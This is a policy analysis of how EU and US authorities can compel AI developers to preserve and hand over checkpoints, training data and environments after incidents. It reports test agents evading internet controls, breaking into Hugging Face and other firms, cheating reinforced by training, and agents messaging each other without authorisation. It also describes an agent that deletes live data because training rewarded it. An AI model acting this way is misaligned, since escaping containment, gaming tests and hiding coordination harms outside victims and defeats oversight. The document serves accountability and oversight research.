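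Article 74 would work very well for an authority investigating a biased hiring system. However, if the system's maker had only fine-tuned another company's model, it could hand over its own fine-tuning data but not the data used to train the original model. A national authority that could not complete its investigation for this reason could ask the AI Office for help under Article 75. The AI Office would have 30 days to supply any information it considered relevant about the model.

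The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duties now apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, a delay of 16 months, and from August 2028 for regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

The Commission is also preparing a separate procedural regulation for cases about AI systems. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute broadly supported the draft's rules on access to the case file and on limitation periods, but asked for better protection for third parties that give the Commission information. That protection would matter to a retailer whose business depended on the developer it was reporting.

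### The deleted database in Brussels

Suppose the retailer is Belgian and the developer is a Californian company with an office in Dublin. The developer made both the agent and the underlying model. The model is in the systemic-risk class and came onto the market in 2026.

The retailer can complain to Belgium's market surveillance authority. EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces Article 85, which gives this right to anyone with grounds to think that a company has violated the Act. Because the same company made the agent and the model, the Belgian authority would ask the AI Office to take the case. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and by then the developer may have deleted its deployment logs. As soon as it heard of the complaint, the AI Office could order the developer to keep them.

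But the retention order, like an inspection of the Dublin office, must help the AI Office enforce a rule about AI systems, and the agent may not have broken one. Tidying a retailer's servers is not a high-risk use. An agent can also delete the wrong database without violating the remaining rules for systems, which mostly ban practices such as harmful manipulation and require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

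The AI Office would therefore have to rely mainly on the rules for models, where the developer has a relevant duty but the Commission has weaker powers. It would need to treat the deletion as a possible sign of systemic risk. One lost database is unlikely to be enough, but the argument becomes much stronger if thousands of European companies use the same agent and several have lost data in the same way.

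The AI Office might start with an informal "structured dialogue" about the developer's tests and safeguards. It would then send a request under Article 91 for the model's documentation, any internal tests in which the agent deleted live data, and an explanation of how training scored deletions. It could also ask for the scoring code as additional information. The developer might reply that it had rewarded "efficient storage management" and blame the retailer's instruction.

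The AI Office could find that answer insufficient, consult the board and move to an evaluation. Because the model has systemic risk, the AI Office could also have skipped the questions. In its decision, the Commission might demand the version of the model the retailer had used, staff-level access to it, two earlier checkpoints and the code of the clean-up environment. The developer would probably provide the model and contest the rest.

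The Commission could appoint outside experts to rebuild the retailer's servers and run the agent on them hundreds of times with its logging switched off. Those runs could show whether the retailer's wording caused the behavior, but tracing it to training would require the checkpoints and the environment's code. Those would be the developer's most useful evidence, but they are also what the Commission has the least certain right to obtain.

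If the developer refused all access, the Commission could send it preliminary findings. The developer would have at least 21 days to answer in no more than 50 pages, plus supporting evidence. The Commission could then fine the developer, but under the rules for models it could not search the developer's offices for the checkpoints. The threat of restricting the model in the EU might be more persuasive than a fine.

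Staffing could be another obstacle. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and cites a report recommending that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team would have good reason to prioritize cases about cyberattacks or biological weapons over one about a retailer's lost records.

Even if a successful investigation forced the developer to retrain its agent, the retailer might still have no proof of what had gone wrong to support its claim for damages in a Belgian court. The Commission must protect the developer's trade secrets, and the implementing regulation does not require it to publish the results of an evaluation, although Uuk had asked for a public summary. The AI Office may use anything it collects through its new powers over AI systems only to enforce the Act.

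## The first uses of the EU powers, August to December 2026

The AI Office first used its powers over general-purpose models on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it received them. By early December it had sent a broad set of questions to the main developers, and more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked other organizations during tests. There is no public sign that it has demanded a model's weights.

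### How test agents reached real systems

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. During a test of hacking skills in July, several of OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, was responsible for most of the activity. Its agents were supposed to work separately but shared discoveries on an improvised message board.

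OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. In late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The agents also got into other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI partly blamed training for the research model's behavior. It searched the transcripts of a training run that had contributed to the model and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during the run. Training then reinforced the cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to cheat in the hacking test. Unauthorized messages between agents also increased during the run, and OpenAI believes this came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.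 Someone investigating the deleted database would need the developer's training transcripts to do the same kind of analysis.

OpenAI also named causes outside training. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test also lacked the safeguards OpenAI gives its customers. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Training may have created the tendency and the missing safeguards may have let it do harm, but OpenAI's account does not show how much each contributed.

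OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The tests used environments from Irregular, an outside security company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.

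That explanation leaves out some of the differences between the models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that its target was real, but this did not make it stop. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, after persuading itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic conceded that this behavior was not ideal and said it would focus more training on it. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. All three had received the same false assurance about internet access, so their different reactions suggest that training also mattered. But they were working on different tasks, and Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents. In its later stock market prospectus, Anthropic counted four models.

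Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also in tests by Irregular. Gemini guessed a password in one run and used login details from public repositories in two others, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Irregular explained that a fictional company in its tests shared its name with a real internet domain, and that some test environments had internet access by mistake. Google said it did not consider the behavior misalignment and that Gemini stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies. Google confirmed the incident in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026).

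### What outsiders could check

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates left out the training runs in May and June.

A commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's shorter post quotes some, but the company chose the excerpts. No outsider appears to have checked its finding that training reinforced the cheating.

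Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript. It also said it was discussing a review in which METR would see every transcript and could query the relevant models. For Google's incident, outsiders had mainly Google's statement and Irregular's report. They therefore could not easily tell whether Google and Anthropic said less about training because it mattered less in their cases or because they had investigated it less closely.

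### The requests of August 24

The AI Office appears to have sent its first requests on August 24, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU. Some websites give August 29, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests by August 26.

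The AI Office sent the requests to more than 30 developers, according to an Agence Europe report cited in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). It asked how they protected their models against security threats, let outsiders test them and monitored them after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later said that the security questions covered whether models ran in environments they could not break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

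The AI Office also pressed developers that had not published summaries of their training data, as most apparently had not by January.

The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Ignoring one of the AI Office's letters would be riskier, because the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

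In the reported questions, the AI Office did not ask for weights, checkpoints or reinforcement-learning environments. It mainly asked developers to describe what they do, as the FTC did in its 2023 demand to OpenAI. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The retailer could use the complaint channel, but a whistleblower might be more useful in a case about training, because an engineer would know which environment to request.

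### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By October 9, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. The news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests that day in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), at least five days before the speech in Dublin by Virkkunen that press coverage often links them to, which she gave on October 14. According to a Euronews report that Constantin cites, both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

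According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a Commission spokesperson later said the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these were the October questions or a follow-up.

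The incidents may be hard even to count, because California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only some of those it acknowledged to state investigators. The FTC is also investigating both companies, so American and European officials may receive overlapping accounts. If they were able to compare these accounts, they could learn from any differences.

The reported questions do not cover what the models' training had rewarded. The AI Office has good grounds to ask, because OpenAI has described a particular training run, the behavior that increased during it and the possible link to the break-in. The AI Office could request the scoring code for the tasks in which training reinforced cheating. It could also ask to test the research model, whose weights OpenAI says it has quarantined.

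OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. In early December the Commission said it was still assessing their answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither the questions nor the replies are public in full. Press reports do not mention a similar request to Google about Gemini.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

OpenAI's research model was never on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to it. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act as "product legislation", centred on when a company puts a product on the market or into service. He saw no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

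The text of the Act supports both sides. A hacking test on an internal research model seems to fit the exemption for research and testing before release. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks including those that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if the duty began only at release.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that OpenAI's test met that description once the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could reply that the phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, which seems the more natural reading.

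OpenAI would have more trouble using the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running that model reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, around the same time, and the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. The Commission would still have to show that the company offered the model in the EU. In September it declined to discuss which versions were available there, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

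Developers could also object to the timing. The break-ins happened between April and July, before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules, although the duties had applied since August 2025. The Commission could weaken this objection by investigating how the companies have assessed and handled the risks since August 2.

Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg it could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that the Commission could also examine whether the companies kept the promises they made in signing the EU's code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. Pandit also warned that a developer could tell the regulator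 it had shut down the offending model and moved on to a different one.

The outcome will determine how much training evidence the AI Office can seek. On the Commission's reading, the office could ask about the training run in which OpenAI saw cheating increase, even if no customer used the resulting model. The narrower reading would require the office to connect that run to a model on the market.

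### The incident OpenAI did not report

In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the AI Act required. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of the Hugging Face hack.

The Commission's position on RubyGems is consistent with its view that the Act covers models in testing. A court might reject that view. If it did, and the models involved were not yet on the market, OpenAI would have had no duty to report.

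A prompt report could have alerted the AI Office weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It could not have enforced a demand for evidence before August 2, but could have asked OpenAI informally how its agents had got out. There is no public sign of a penalty for the missing report.

### Staff and the next steps

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. That is little more than one person for each developer that received the August requests.

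The volume of evidence could overwhelm a team of that size. One person spending five minutes on each of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed would need nearly seven years of full-time work. Anthropic found its three incidents within two days, presumably with automated searches. The AI Office could use similar tools, but it would first need the transcripts. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

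Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but should get more political backing, resources and technical expertise. In November, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers say about their computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

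The table shows how far the Commission had publicly gone by December 6, 2026.

| Power | Known use |
|---|---|
| Requests for information | More than 30 developers from August 24; questions about the break-ins to OpenAI and Anthropic by October 9 |
| Formal proceedings | None announced; reportedly in preparation against OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluation of a model | No decision announced |
| Access to weights | No demand announced |
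| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None announced, though a spokesman mentioned the possibility on September 11 |
| Fine | None announced |

The Commission confirmed in December that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January, according to Stanciuc. The Commission could order an evaluation and ask for weights without waiting for proceedings. For OpenAI's research model, however, it would probably have to defend its reading of the research exemption first.

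## Whether developers must keep checkpoints, datasets and training environments

Many rules require developers to keep documents about training, but almost none require them to keep the checkpoints, datasets or training environments themselves. Suppose the FTC or the AI Office demands two earlier checkpoints of the agent that deleted the retailer's database, but the developer erased them in a routine clean-up months ago. The developer can truthfully answer that it has nothing to produce, and it faces no penalty unless a rule required it to keep them.

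An investigator might learn from a document only that the developer rewarded "efficient storage management", whereas the scoring code would show how many points the deletion earned.

### Duties that apply before anything goes wrong

The EU has the longest retention periods. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for 10 years after the model reaches the market. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) also commits its signatories to keeping earlier versions for the same period. If server clean-up tasks first appear in the third version of the documentation, an investigator would know roughly when the developer added them.

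The code's safety chapter, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers models with systemic risk. Signatories keep descriptions of the model's architecture, safety tests and safeguards for at least 10 years, and records of serious incidents for at least five. After serious harm to property, they must send a first report within 15 days. The root cause analysis can wait until the final report, which is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. Resolving it may involve retraining the model, and the chapter does not require the developer to save the failed version first.

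The AI Act also requires developers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems and only if the logs are under the developer's control. This duty takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and it would not cover an agent that tidies a retailer's servers.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it to keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rule. Neither law requires a developer to keep a model after reporting it to the state.

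| Rule | What the developer or its representative keeps | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, held by a foreign developer's EU representative | 10 years after the model reaches the market |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system reaches the market |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs of the system's operation | 6 months |
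| EU code of practice | Model documentation, including earlier versions | 10 years after the model reaches the market |
| EU code of practice, systemic risk | Records of serious incidents | 5 years |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Information redacted from published safety documents | 5 years |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | 6 months |

None of the rules in the table covers weights, checkpoints, datasets or environments. The backup requirement in China's national standard comes closest, but a copy of the current model would satisfy it.

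### Duties that begin after an incident

In the United States, the main protection is section 1519 of Title 18, a criminal law that forbids destroying, altering or hiding a record, document or tangible object in order to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, and the law can apply before an investigation has started if the person acted in anticipation of one. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover a fisherman who had thrown undersized fish overboard. The lead opinion limited "tangible object" to things people use to record or preserve information, a description that fits a drive full of checkpoints well.

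Section 1519 requires an intention to obstruct, so it does not stop ordinary deletion. An engineer who erases old checkpoints on the usual schedule, without knowing about the retailer's complaint, does not violate it.

The retailer can improve its position by writing to the developer at once. In US federal courts, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A letter describing the deleted database and naming the model version would make it hard for the developer to claim that it didn't expect one. But if electronic evidence is lost, a judge can impose the harshest penalties only if the company meant to deprive the other side of that evidence. One such penalty is telling the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavorable to the company.

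Article 72 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the European Commission order a very large platform or search engine to retain all documents the Commission considers necessary to assess compliance, without having to prove intent. According to Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records*, the Commission told X in January 2025 to preserve documents about its recommender system, amid claims that X had amplified far-right content during the German election campaign.

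GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reported that the Commission extended that order a year later to internal documents and data about Grok. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* called the order preventive and noted that the Commission had not yet opened an investigation. It did so 18 days after the announcement.

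The main advantage of these orders is speed. It is less clear what the Grok order preserves. The Commission announced that the order covered "data", but Article 72 mentions only documents, and the Commission sent the order to X, although xAI trained Grok. The order expires on December 31, 2026, unless the Commission extends it again.

Britain has a narrower duty to preserve data after a child's death. Since September 30, 2025, Ofcom has had to issue a data preservation notice when a coroner gives it certain information about the death, according to Ofcom's *Statement* (2025). The company must then keep data about the child's online activity, such as content, searches, friend lists and channels the child followed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted statement on consultation on data preservation notices*. Companies complied with all 26 notices in the last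 three months of 2025 and all 93 in 2026 up to May 29, according to Ofcom's *section 101 requests and section 163 of the online safety act*.

If a child had confided in a chatbot on a service the law covers, a notice could preserve the conversation but not the model that generated the replies. An expert might then be unable to check whether that model would give another child the same answers. The notices still show that preservation can become routine when officials do not first have to decide whether the company did anything wrong.

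### Whether the AI Office can order a developer to keep a model

The AI Office can issue retention orders for the AI systems it supervises under the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It has no express power to issue them for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's implementing regulation does not mention preserving evidence.

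Interim measures are the nearest substitute. An order to save two checkpoints would be much milder than keeping a model off the market, but it would face the same objection, that the Act does not allow interim measures against models. The regulation also requires a risk of serious damage to the public interest, and the Commission would struggle to show that one retailer's lost database meets that requirement.

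A quick request under Article 91 might work better. The AI Office could identify the checkpoints and scoring code it wanted and set a short deadline. A developer that deleted them after receiving the request would risk a fine for failing to comply, and would struggle to claim that the deletion was accidental. However, the request would protect only material that the AI Office knew enough about to describe.

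Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of 10 years. A developer could still delete the relevant checkpoints in the first week without breaking any retention rule, provided nobody had asked for them.

### What airlines must keep after an accident

Unlike AI law, US aviation law requires an aircraft's operator to preserve evidence after an accident or a serious incident, even if nobody has ordered it to. The operator must keep the wreckage, the flight and voice recordings, and all records about the aircraft's operation and maintenance and about its crew until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of the material or releases it. Until then, the operator may move wreckage only to rescue people, protect the wreckage from further damage or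 protect the public. It must also keep its internal documents about the event until the NTSB allows it to discard them.

The investigation of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shows where such a duty can fail. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Investigators recovered the panel and found signs that the bolts meant to hold it in place had been missing. But they had no cockpit voice recording, because the recorder kept only the last two hours and nobody had stopped it in time. Boeing could not find a record of removing the panel at its factory four months earlier, and its security cameras had recorded over their footage of the work. Congress responded later in 2024 by requiring voice recorders that keep 25 hours.

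An AI developer's deployment logs are like an aircraft's cockpit recording, and its training artifacts are like the manufacturer's factory records. A duty to preserve material that begins only when an incident occurs cannot save what the developer has already deleted, so a second rule must require developers to keep certain material for a minimum period.

Preservation is easier for an AI developer than for an airline in one respect, because the developer can store an exact copy of the failed model and keep serving customers with a repaired version. Deciding which events should trigger the duty to preserve is harder. Aviation law lists the events an operator must report, but many harmful mistakes by an AI agent look like ordinary software errors at first.

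### The cost of keeping checkpoints

Storage is cheap compared with training. Large models commonly store each weight in 2 bytes, so one copy of a model with 1 trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up:

10^12 weights × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

A copy from which the developer can resume training is larger because it also contains the optimizer state, the running averages that determine how far the next training step moves each weight. For each weight, a common setup adds two 4-byte averages and a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight, which brings the total to 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes.

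Suppose the developer keeps 100 checkpoints from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table is based on assumed monthly prices of $20 per terabyte for immediately available storage and $1 per terabyte for an archive that takes hours to retrieve. These are close to large cloud companies' list prices in 2025.

| What the developer keeps | Total size | Immediate storage, per year | Archive, per year |
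|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of the weights | 200 terabytes | $48,000 | $2,400 |
| 100 copies with optimizer state | 1,400 terabytes | $336,000 | $16,800 |

Even the most expensive option for storing the checkpoints would cost about $1.7 million over five years, or about 1 percent of the cost of training the model. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take roughly 83 million chip-hours if each chip completes 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, which would cost about $170 million at $2 per chip-hour.

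Investigators do not always need the optimizer state. To find out when the agent began deleting live data, they can run the test on the weights alone. They need copies that include the optimizer state if they want to repeat part of the training faithfully and see whether the behavior disappears without certain rewards. A sensible compromise would be to keep the optimizer state only at the start of each stage of training.

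The pretraining text is also practical to store. At about 4 bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take up about 80 terabytes, as much as 40 copies of the weights. Images and video could take far more.

A rule that required developers to keep everything would be expensive. Developers save checkpoints often so they can recover from crashes, and then delete most of them. If a developer saved a full checkpoint every hour of a 35-day run, storing all 840 for immediate access would cost about $2.8 million a year. Developers also train many experimental models they never release, so a rule covering every run would cost much more than one covering only the runs behind released models.

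### Why environments are harder to keep than weights

A reinforcement-learning environment is harder to preserve than a set of weights, which is a fixed collection of numbers that will be the same in 10 years if copied perfectly. The database agent's clean-up tasks, for example, might run on a particular version of an operating system, download software from a public library and send each attempt to another AI model for scoring. Saving the task files would not preserve the operating system, the downloaded software or the scoring model.

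Outside services are the hardest part of a training environment to preserve. If an environment lets a model search the web, the results will be different a month later. The developer can record the responses and play them back, but a new version of the model may make a request that has no recorded response. A scoring model rented from another company may no longer be available, or may have changed without notice.

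An environment that installs the latest software may also behave differently next year. A new version of a database program might, for example, require confirmation before deleting anything. Developers can reduce this problem by saving the whole software package, known as a container image, and recording the exact version of every component. They would have to do this during training, because reconstructing the package years later may be impossible.

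Other companies may own parts of the environment. If a license for textbooks or a commercial program expires, the developer may have no right to keep its copy. Contractors build some environments and may run them on their own computers. The tests in which Claude models broke into real systems used environments from Irregular, so a duty on Anthropic alone might not have preserved those environments. A retention law would therefore have to cover contractors or make developers write the duty into their contracts.

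A developer that can't rerun everything could still save much of the useful evidence. The scoring code, task instructions and scored transcripts are mostly text. In the database case, they would show whether the agent earned points for deleting live data, even if the original servers no longer existed.

### Objections and proposals

The most serious objection to a retention requirement is the risk of theft. Every stored copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target, and early checkpoints can be especially dangerous because they may predate the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Keeping encrypted copies on disconnected drives, and requiring two or more people to unlock them, would reduce the risk without eliminating it. Developers already accept some of this risk. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models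 for at least as long as the company exists. The promise does not cover earlier checkpoints, datasets or training environments.

Privacy law can require developers to delete data. The GDPR lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, but makes exceptions where EU or member state law requires the company to keep it or where the company needs it for legal claims. An EU retention duty could therefore fit within the GDPR, but a Californian one would not automatically qualify for an exception. Orders to delete unlawfully trained models would also need an exception for sealed evidence.

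Broad orders also create privacy problems. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times'* copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this undermined its promises to users. Its duty to save new output ended that September. An order limited to the retailer's account would have affected almost nobody else.

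Legislators have come closer to requiring developers to keep records of safety tests than to requiring them to keep checkpoints, datasets or training environments. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers keep enough detail about their safety tests for outsiders to repeat them. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar rule when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to PYMNTS. It also required developers to keep their safety protocols for as long as they deployed a model and for five years afterward, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). An amendment, signed on March 27, 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, repealed both rules before they could take effect.

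In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious scheme for checking whether developers obey limits on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights they were processing, and developers would keep a transcript of each run, including its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with the transcript and repeat short segments of the training to see whether the transcript was genuine. The transcript would contain much of what the retailer needs and make it harder for a developer to substitute a less incriminating checkpoint after an incident, although Shavit did not design the scheme for investigating accidents.

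In a cheaper version, developers would register a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, with an outside custodian whenever they saved an important checkpoint or changed an environment. The custodian would hold no weights that could be stolen. An investigator could later use the hash to confirm that a file had not changed, though the developer would still have to keep the file.

Any such rule would also have to cover models that are never released. OpenAI has quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but it could have deleted them under a rule that covered only released models.

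## Bills before the US Congress in 2026 and the access they would create

Congress could settle many of the disputes over access to training artifacts by naming those artifacts in a statute. By early December 2026, its members had proposed several laws for the most capable models, but none had passed.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act drafted by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Two earlier bills are more detailed about access to evidence. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 specifies what outside inspectors may see, and a Senate bill from 2025 expressly covers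 weights and training data.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original bill on July 23 with four cosponsors, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925.

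The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations but imposes most of its duties on companies that also spend heavily. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It is "very large" if they earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

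The bill would require reports of more incidents than California does. Unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had difficulty treating the attack on Hugging Face as something it didn't have to report. Developers would have 72 hours to report, and the department could issue regulations requiring them to include more information, such as the cause.

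Members of the public could also file reports, so the retailer could report its deleted database itself, but officials would not have to review the report. The bill also does not define loss of control, and the developer would probably argue that its agent had followed an instruction and stopped when the job was done.

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. The auditor would have access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. But the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises, and could forbid copying and restrict note-taking.

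Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report to the department and the developer at least every six months. Its right of access has similar wording, but the developer could impose only reasonable security rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier's reports would have to describe any material limit on its access.

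The most useful clause for investigating a failure lets the department order an extra assessment at any time, including after a critical safety incident. The verifier could then request the failed model, two earlier checkpoints and the scoring code. The Commerce Department's new under secretary for AI security and the attorney general could request the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials. They could therefore obtain training artifacts without a subpoena power, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions none.

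A developer that denies a verifier access could be fined up to $1 million a day. But this fine would not apply to breaches of two duties that matter to an investigator, keeping the supporting materials and showing them to officials. The attorney general would have to ask a court to enforce those duties.

The duty to keep supporting materials lasts at least five years. It would arguably cover the checkpoints and scoring code if the verifier had relied on them. The developer could still delete any checkpoint the verifier had not used, and the clause would not protect evidence in the days between an incident and an assessment.

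The developer could also dispute whether the verifier needed the material. Assessments concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California does, and losing one database falls far short of that. A verifier would have a much better argument after the Hugging Face attack, because an unsupervised cyberattack could cause catastrophic damage.

### A bill that names weights and training data

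Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in 2025. The bill would require developers to take part in a federal testing program and provide any materials requested, including code, training data and model weights, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Developers could not deploy an advanced system without complying, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

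| Material | FRONTIER Act, July version | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not named in the access clauses, though "systems" or "materials" could cover them | Named |
| Training data | Not named, though "materials" or "records" could cover it | Named |
| Checkpoints | Not named, though "materials" could cover them | Earlier versions of the weights, so probably covered |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Not named, though "systems" or "materials" could cover them | Scoring code is probably covered as code |
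| Logs | Covered as "records" if reasonably necessary | Not named, but the list of materials is open-ended |
| Who receives the material | Auditors and verifiers; officials can see what supports a verifier's report | The federal testing program |

S. 2938 would avoid most of the arguments about whether a model is a document or a record, but its purpose is to test models for dangerous abilities and behavior, not to investigate accidents. Officials would use the results to write a plan for overseeing advanced AI, with recommendations on licensing, according to the text on congress.wiki. An investigator of the deleted database would have to persuade the program's officials to request the scoring code and share what they found.

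### Private verifiers or government evaluators

The three newest proposals differ mainly in who would examine the models. Hashim and colleagues report that MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organizations. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as bank examiners work in the offices of the largest banks. The evaluators would test models before the companies released them or used them internally.

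Government evaluators would have their own test results from before a failure. If the agent had deleted live data in one of their tests in March, the developer could not leave that test out of the account it gave in June. Evaluators who had spent months with the company's staff might also know about the clean-up environment, so they could ask for it by name.

However, the evaluators would also need training records to find out which reward had taught the agent to delete things. Hashim and colleagues do not mention subpoenas, weights, datasets, checkpoints or logs in describing SAFE or MONITOR. SAFE would let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, limit how fast a company's models improve or the "inputs to the development of frontier models", but CAISI could hardly check those inputs without seeing training logs.

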